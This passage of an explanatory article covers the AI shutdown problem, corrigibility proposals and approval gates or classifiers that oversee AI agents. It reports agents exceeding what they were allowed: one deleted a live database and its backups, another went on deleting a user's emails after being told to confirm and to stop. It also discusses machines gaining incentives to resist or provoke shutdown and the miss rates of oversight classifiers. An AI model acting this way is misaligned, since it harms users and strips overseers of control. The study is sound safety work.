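If the assistant always asks, the user must decide without knowing whether the code is the older or the newer version. Running it is worth −1 on average on the older system (version 1.0) and 2 on the newer one (version 2.0), so the user should refuse on the older system and agree on the newer one, for an overall average of 1. Under the best plan, the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, so the user knows which code a request is about. This raises the average to 1.75.

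This assistant bypasses a perfectly rational user for the user's own benefit, but a user cannot easily distinguish it from a faulty assistant that does the same thing. If the assistant could tell the user in its request which code it had, that would solve the problem here, because the user could then choose correctly in all four cases, for an average of 2.

Garber and colleagues prove that a machine loses nothing by always deferring to a person who knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information or letting the two exchange limited messages sometimes makes the machine defer less under the best joint plan.

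### Paying a machine to shut down

A designer could instead reward the machine for shutting down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, examined this before the off-switch game existed. They call a machine corrigible if it tolerates or assists people's attempts to correct it, does not deceive or manipulate them, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and preserves their ability to correct it as it changes. For the simpler case of a shutdown button, they set five conditions:

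1. The machine shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the button from being pressed.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or make others press it.
4. It has an incentive to build other machines only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

Suppose carrying on is worth 10 points to the machine. If shutting down earns 4, the machine will give up almost 6 points to avoid a shutdown that would otherwise be certain. If shutting down earns 15, it will give up almost 5 to bring one about, perhaps by doing something so harmful that people press the button. Only equal rewards remove both incentives, and a fixed shutdown reward won't stay equal because the value of carrying on keeps changing.

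Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed making the machine indifferent to whether people stop it. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, a compensating adjustment keeps the machine's expected score the same whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. The machine then shuts down when told to and will not give up any score to influence the decision, but it fails in two other ways.

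The machine will not accept even a tiny loss to keep the shutdown button working. If it writes software to control heavy construction equipment, and making that software obey the button takes slightly longer, it will leave the feature out. The compensation offsets what the machine loses in a shutdown but gives it no reason to make sure the shutdown succeeds.

The machine can also gain by arranging for bad luck to trigger a shutdown. Suppose it earns 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, which is worth 5 on average. It could build an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. It would then stay on only when the coin lands heads, so it calculates that staying on is worth 10. Its compensation for a shutdown is therefore also 10, and building the arm appears to double its average score.

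Soares and colleagues also doubt that penalties for manipulation would help, because the machine would still have a reason to look for manipulation that the penalties don't cover. They concluded that no proposal met all five conditions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can meet them all across a broad class of problems if the machine maximises total reward over time. The proof rules out one way of designing a corrigible machine, so designers may need separate objectives or something other than maximisation.

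*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tests a more elaborate reward scheme in a simple grid world. The agent predicts how much future reward it would get if it rejected a shutdown signal. It receives that amount whether it accepts or rejects the signal, plus a bonus of 8 if it accepts. If it predicts 50, for instance, it gets 50 for rejecting and 58 for accepting. The agent considers only this immediate reward, so it should have little reason to block the signal in advance. The trained agents did not always behave as they should in theory, even in this small world.

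*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes the opposite of indifference, a machine whose goal is to be shut down. If it escaped human control, it would shut itself down before it could do harm. The proposal deliberately breaks the third condition, and Soares and colleagues object that such a machine might manipulate or threaten people into pressing the button. The proposal's supporters think this risk is not very serious. The risk would be smallest if the machine could always switch itself off, but then it might never do any work.

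### Machines with no preference about how long they run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since stated the shutdown problem more generally. In his 2024 theorem, as Thorstad describes it, an agent can prevent people from pressing a shutdown button, leave the button alone or press it. Thornley makes six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are consistent and depend on results, not on whether it has interfered with the button. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects after carrying on to what it expects after a shutdown. If it prefers the shutdown, it will press the button itself.

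Thorstad replies that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but may drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's wishes may change its preference when asked to shut down, because the request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. This reply is reasonable for a machine that interprets the request correctly, but Carey's faulty robot would misinterpret it.

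Thornley's own approach is to train agents that have no preference between a shorter and a longer run, only between runs of the same length. Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose experiments Thorstad describes, trained agents to collect coins in grid worlds where pressing a button gave them more time. They measured neutrality as

$$-\sum_{l} P(l)\,\log_2 P(l),$$

where $P(l)$ is the probability that the agent's run has length $l$. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the longer run 90% of the time scores 0.47. The agents came close to the highest possible scores for both neutrality and "usefulness", which compares the coins they collected with the most they could have collected in a run of that length.

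Thorstad objects that this measure misses a large loss. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 100 in a longer one. A neutral agent chooses each option half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average, yet it receives the maximum score for usefulness. An ordinary agent would always choose the longer run and collect 100. Neutrality doesn't guarantee obedience either, because the neutral agent still gives itself more time in half of its runs. But it has no reason to make sacrifices for that extra time, which could matter a great deal if resisting shutdown were difficult or used up resources.

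A machine may also learn a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. Krakovna and Kramár (2023) considered a machine that gets the chance to shut down in a situation unlike any in its training. They found that if every goal that fits the training is equally likely, most of those goals can favour carrying on, because there are many ways to continue and only one way to stop. Thorstad doubts that the goals are equally likely, since modern systems apply what they have learned to new cases. He argues that a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. But he accepts that training could usefully include more practice with shutdown requests.

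### Asking too much or too little

The same trade-off affects how often a machine asks for help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot designed to be more uncertain than the evidence justified. It had a stronger incentive to wait for the person but was less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident machine is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

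Training can cause either problem even if the machine estimates its chance of error exactly. In the earlier example, an error costs 1,000 and a question costs 20, so if the person always answers correctly, the machine should ask when its chance of error is above 2%. The table shows what the machine would learn to do under some invented scoring schemes.

| How training scores the machine | Chance of error above which it learns to ask |
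|---|---|
| In proportion to the real costs | 2% |
| 1 point for a correct result, 0 for an error, minus 0.2 for a question | 20% |
| The same, but graders miss half of the errors and award the point | 40% |
| The same as the second row, but questions are free | 0% |

With a 10% chance of error, the machines in the second and third rows act alone and lose an average of 100, whereas asking would have lost them 20. The machine in the last row asks whenever it has any uncertainty, which could overwhelm the people who answer. If the scheme awarded points for asking, the machine could gain by asking questions it could already answer, much as an excessive reward for shutdown gives a machine an incentive to get itself shut down.

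Real training schemes can be just as lopsided. Jiang and colleagues trained their exploring robot with points that made an alert worthwhile whenever the chance of progress was above about 14%, or 8% when the reward was highest, assuming that staying silent earned nothing. Thresholds this low may suit someone supervising one robot, but would probably produce too many alerts for someone supervising 40.

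Errors that graders miss are harder to deal with, because they make acting alone look better than it is. If graders know that they miss half of the errors, they can compensate by deducting twice as many points for each one they catch, which brings the threshold in the third row back to 20%. This stops working if the machine learns which errors graders are likely to miss.

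## Approvals, questions and interruptions in AI agents

Training affects how often an AI agent asks for help, but engineers can also block certain actions until a person approves them. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that carries out tasks with software tools. It might search a mailbox, run commands on a computer or change a database. The model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next action.

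Mistakes by AI agents can do a lot of damage. In 2026, an agent that was reportedly working on a test system deleted PocketOS's live database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them, according to *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

### How an approval gate works

An approval gate is software that holds an agent's action until a person has approved it. It usually works like this:

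1. The model proposes an action, such as deleting certain records.
2. The gate compares the action with its rules and pauses the task if the action needs approval.
3. The gate saves the proposed action and the state of the task, so that the agent can later continue from the same point.
4. A person sees the request and approves or rejects it.
5. After an approval, the gate carries out the action it saved. After a rejection, the model has to find another way or stop.
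6. If nobody answers in time, the request expires, and the gate rejects the action or passes the request to someone else.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for programmers, uses expense claims as an example. Because the software saves the state, a claim can wait for months without keeping the agent running. The sample code sends a reminder after four hours, passes the claim to a manager after a day and stops waiting after a week.

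An approval gate is at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the machine needs the person's agreement before it acts. If the gate treated silence as consent, it would be at level 6.

A long wait can make an approval out of date. A request to delete 300 records might cover 900 a week later, so the gate should recheck the action before carrying it out and request approval again if anything important has changed.

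The approval gate has to be separate from the model. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A language model may misinterpret such an instruction or fail to follow it, because the instruction is only more text in its input. That input may also contain a prompt injection, a hostile instruction hidden in an email or web page.

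A separate gate works regardless of what text the model produces, as long as the agent has no other way to reach the tool. If the agent has the database password and can run any command, it can write a program that deletes the records directly, so only the gate should have the password.

### One task under four kinds of supervision

Suppose a shop manager tells an agent to "clean up the old customer accounts". She means 300 duplicates left over from a software change. The agent takes "old" to mean unused for a year, which covers 12,000 accounts. It plans 40 actions. The first 39 only read data, and the last permanently deletes the accounts.

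| Kind of supervision | What the manager does | What prevents the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Answers 40 requests | She is still reading carefully at the 40th |
| Approval by risk and reversibility | Answers one request | The gate recognises the deletion as risky, and she notices the number of accounts |
| Clarifying question | Answers one question | The agent realises that "old" is ambiguous |
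| Running freely, with interruption | Watches the agent work | She notices the mistake and stops the agent in time |

Requiring approval only for risky actions takes much less of the manager's effort than requiring it for every action, but it depends on correctly identifying what each action does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a script, where approving the command also approves whatever code the script contains. The paper traces some user-reported file damage to approval requests of this kind.

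The agent could also make the action less risky. If it archived the accounts and deleted them a month later, it could do the archiving without approval. Few actions may need a gate if it covers only irreversible ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. The estimate comes from Anthropic's own model, Claude, which could not always distinguish real actions from tests.

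A clarifying question corrects the goal before the agent has done any work, but it doesn't catch later errors. The agent might learn that the manager means duplicates and then write a command that deletes the wrong ones. It therefore makes sense to have the agent ask a question at the start and also require approval before the deletion. The agent can reasonably run the 39 actions that only read data without stopping to ask, if it is allowed to see the data and cannot send it elsewhere.

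### What happens to half-completed actions

Suppose the agent runs freely and the manager stops it after it has deleted 5,000 accounts. Stopping the model prevents it from proposing new actions, but a command it has already sent may keep running. The stop also has to reach any other agents the first agent has started and jobs it has scheduled.

The software then has to finish the current action, reverse it or leave it at a safe point, as an industrial control system does when an operator halts it between operating one valve and the next. A database can reverse changes that are grouped into a transaction, because it applies either all of them or none. If the agent puts all 12,000 deletions in one transaction and the manager interrupts it, the database restores every account, which is called a rollback. If the agent deletes the accounts in batches of 1,000, each in its own transaction, the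 first five batches are already final and a rollback affects only the sixth. To restore the 5,000 accounts in those five batches, the manager needs a backup that the agent could not delete.

Rolling back a database transaction doesn't undo emails or payments. If the agent has already told 5,000 customers that their accounts are closed, the best it can do is send a correction. Agents should therefore leave such steps until last.

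An interruption can also leave the agent unable to tell whether its last action went through. If the connection fails just after the agent sends a payment, repeating the payment may pay the supplier twice, while doing nothing may leave the bill unpaid. Programmers usually solve this by giving each payment a unique number so the bank's software can ignore a repeat.

Whoever continues the task needs to know which steps are complete, which are uncertain and what the agent has promised to other people. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording these commitments alongside the state of the task, so that the agent doesn't simply try again after a failure.

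A rejection can also be ambiguous, because the manager may object to one command or to deleting accounts at all. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend that software let users say which they mean. Otherwise the agent may look for another way to do what the manager has refused.

### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic measured how people use Claude Code, its agent for programmers. A "turn" starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. "Full auto-approve" means the agent runs without manual approval.

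| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop checking every step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but people who keep using the product for hundreds of sessions may have differed from other users from the start. They may also set longer tasks, which would give them more reasons to interrupt in each turn.

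Interruptions are also an imperfect sign of oversight. Users interrupted to add technical information or correct the agent in 32% of cases, but in 17% they stopped it because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help. The data don't show how many mistakes users let pass without interrupting.

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35% of these stops). Another 13% were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval. Claude classified the reasons for stopping. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

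Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 69% said they interrupt or redirect agents, and 52% said they check the result afterwards. Only 48% said they read requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their care, so the true figures may be worse.

### Whether agents ask when instructions are incomplete

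Ji and colleagues tested five agents, each a combination of a model and the software that runs it, on 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction. Some named the exact object to change, while others used only a vague phrase like "the old one". The system and the correct action stayed the same, so any change in behaviour came from the wording.

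The agents asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, depending on the combination. In 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. The clarity of the target mattered most. When the instruction named the target exactly, 68% of the runs in which the agents acted were fully correct, compared with 9% for the vaguest references.

Agents asked more often when the target was unclear, but the possible damage made little difference. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64.0% when it could have affected a shared or live system. Under the basic rule for asking, they should have acted much less often when the stakes were higher.

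The surrounding software also affected how often agents asked questions. One model asked in 32% of runs with its maker's software but in 10.5% with another program, possibly because only the first gave it a specific tool for asking.

These results come from a few mostly small models, so they are weak evidence about the strongest agents. The researchers also ran the agents autonomously with approval requests switched off, which may have discouraged questions, though many people run agents this way. But the researchers' advice to name the exact target is easy to follow.

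Asking helps only if the answer is useful. *Ambig-SWE* (2025), an earlier test of coding agents with incomplete instructions, attributes the improvement from asking mainly to questions that led to usable answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes that an agent ask only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal. In the database example, "Do you mean duplicates or unused accounts?" would reduce that uncertainty, but "Shall I start?" would not, because the manager would say yes in either case.

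### How approval becomes routine

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are harmless, just as most of the drug alerts that doctors override are false. A small study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) gives better evidence that people stop reading. Only 3 of its 16 participants said they read requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these, the request was uninformative in 31, and some reports involved both.

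Even an attentive person may be unable to judge a request from the information it contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor the totals of some invoices but nothing else. The agent copies the full invoices into a file and, several steps later, asks to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, so the request looks harmless.

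They tested four versions of the approval request on 80 volunteers, who each judged six safe and six unsafe actions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
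| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped, although it took longer to read. The benefit of rearranging the facts is less certain, because the estimate is also compatible with no improvement. Half of the actions were unsafe, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Someone who sees one unsafe request in a thousand would probably do worse.

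Sending people only the suspicious requests may not be enough either. In Yan's study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group allowed or denied every action. Another allowed or denied only the ten actions an automatic reviewer had flagged, including all seven excessive ones. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

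| | Decide on every action | Automatic review first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The automatic reviewer flagged every excessive action, but people approved 46% of them. The standing rules decided little in advance, because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they saw.

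These figures probably overstate the number of mistakes, because some people may have wanted the excessive actions they approved, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight or buying travel insurance for $12. That explanation is less convincing for reading private messages, where approval rates ranged from 35% to 74% across the groups.

People appear to examine plans more closely than single actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. Still, a plan to delete 12,000 unused accounts would have revealed the agent's misunderstanding before it acted. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a coding agent, Devin, that asks for approval once it has a plan and again when the code is ready for review.

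### Replacing the person with a classifier

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which replaces most approval requests with an automatic check, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it works. The agent may read files and edit those in its own project without a check. Most other actions go to a classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks them. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an action approved.

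The classifier has a fast first stage that flags anything doubtful and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever is flagged. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

In Anthropic's initial tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 such actions, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The first stage alone would have missed 6.6%, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions.

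In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. It might make the same mistake with an instruction such as "clean up the old customer accounts", which could seem to authorise deleting them.

Anthropic later compared the classifier with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The counts below are calculated from the published totals.

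| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The classifier caught 89% of the commands and the testers caught 13.6%. Testers rejected about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed. People who click through requests tend to miss the same commands as the classifier, so they are a poor backup for it.

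The testers had none of their own work at stake, so they may have been less careful than people using the agent on their own projects. Clearly dangerous commands are also easier for a classifier to judge than ambiguous ones. Anthropic's figures from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

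In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent tests. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested automatic systems on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Yan reports that the systems allowed some actions that went beyond what the user had permitted.

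Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten of them are dangerous. A classifier with the error rates from the initial tests would let through about two of the dangerous actions and block about 40 harmless ones. A person as inattentive as the testers would let through about nine dangerous actions. A person who examined every action carefully might let through none, but would have to judge 10,000 requests. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifier may be worse than review by someone that careful, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

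### How much one person can review

One developer complained to Salerno and colleagues about having to click every ten seconds. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a typical decision took 33 seconds with the most informative request. An agent that works for ten seconds and then waits 33 seconds for approval spends 77% of its time waiting. If only one action in 40 needs approval, it waits less than 8% of the time, and one person could in theory supervise 13 agents. In practice the number would have to be lower to leave spare time for busy moments.

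Fewer approval requests can also mean more finished work to review. According to Anthropic, business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. If reviewers' total time stays the same, they have about 20% less for each change. An organisation that removes approval requests therefore also needs to plan for reviewing finished work.

### Which older findings carry over

Mirsky and colleagues argue that research on adjustable autonomy, including the transfer-of-control strategies behind Electric Elves, could help AI agents decide when to act, ask, wait or return control. To work in these agents, those strategies would also have to account for permissions, uncertain tool results and whether an action can be reversed.

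The mathematical guarantees are harder to transfer to an agent that can run any command. Friday chose among a few actions whose effects its designers had listed, but this kind of agent has no such list and may misunderstand the request from the start. Mirsky and colleagues accept that guarantees for a particular model may fail when an agent misinterprets language, lacks information or uses a tool with unexpected effects.

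Findings about people carry over more directly. The testers' decline from 17% to 5% resembles the fading attention that Bainbridge described in 1983, and people who approve actions flagged by an automatic reviewer need the same time, information and expertise as any other supervisor. The main difference is that waiting is often much safer for software. A car at 130 km/h has to keep driving while its driver gets ready to take over, but an agent can usually wait overnight for an answer before it deletes anything.
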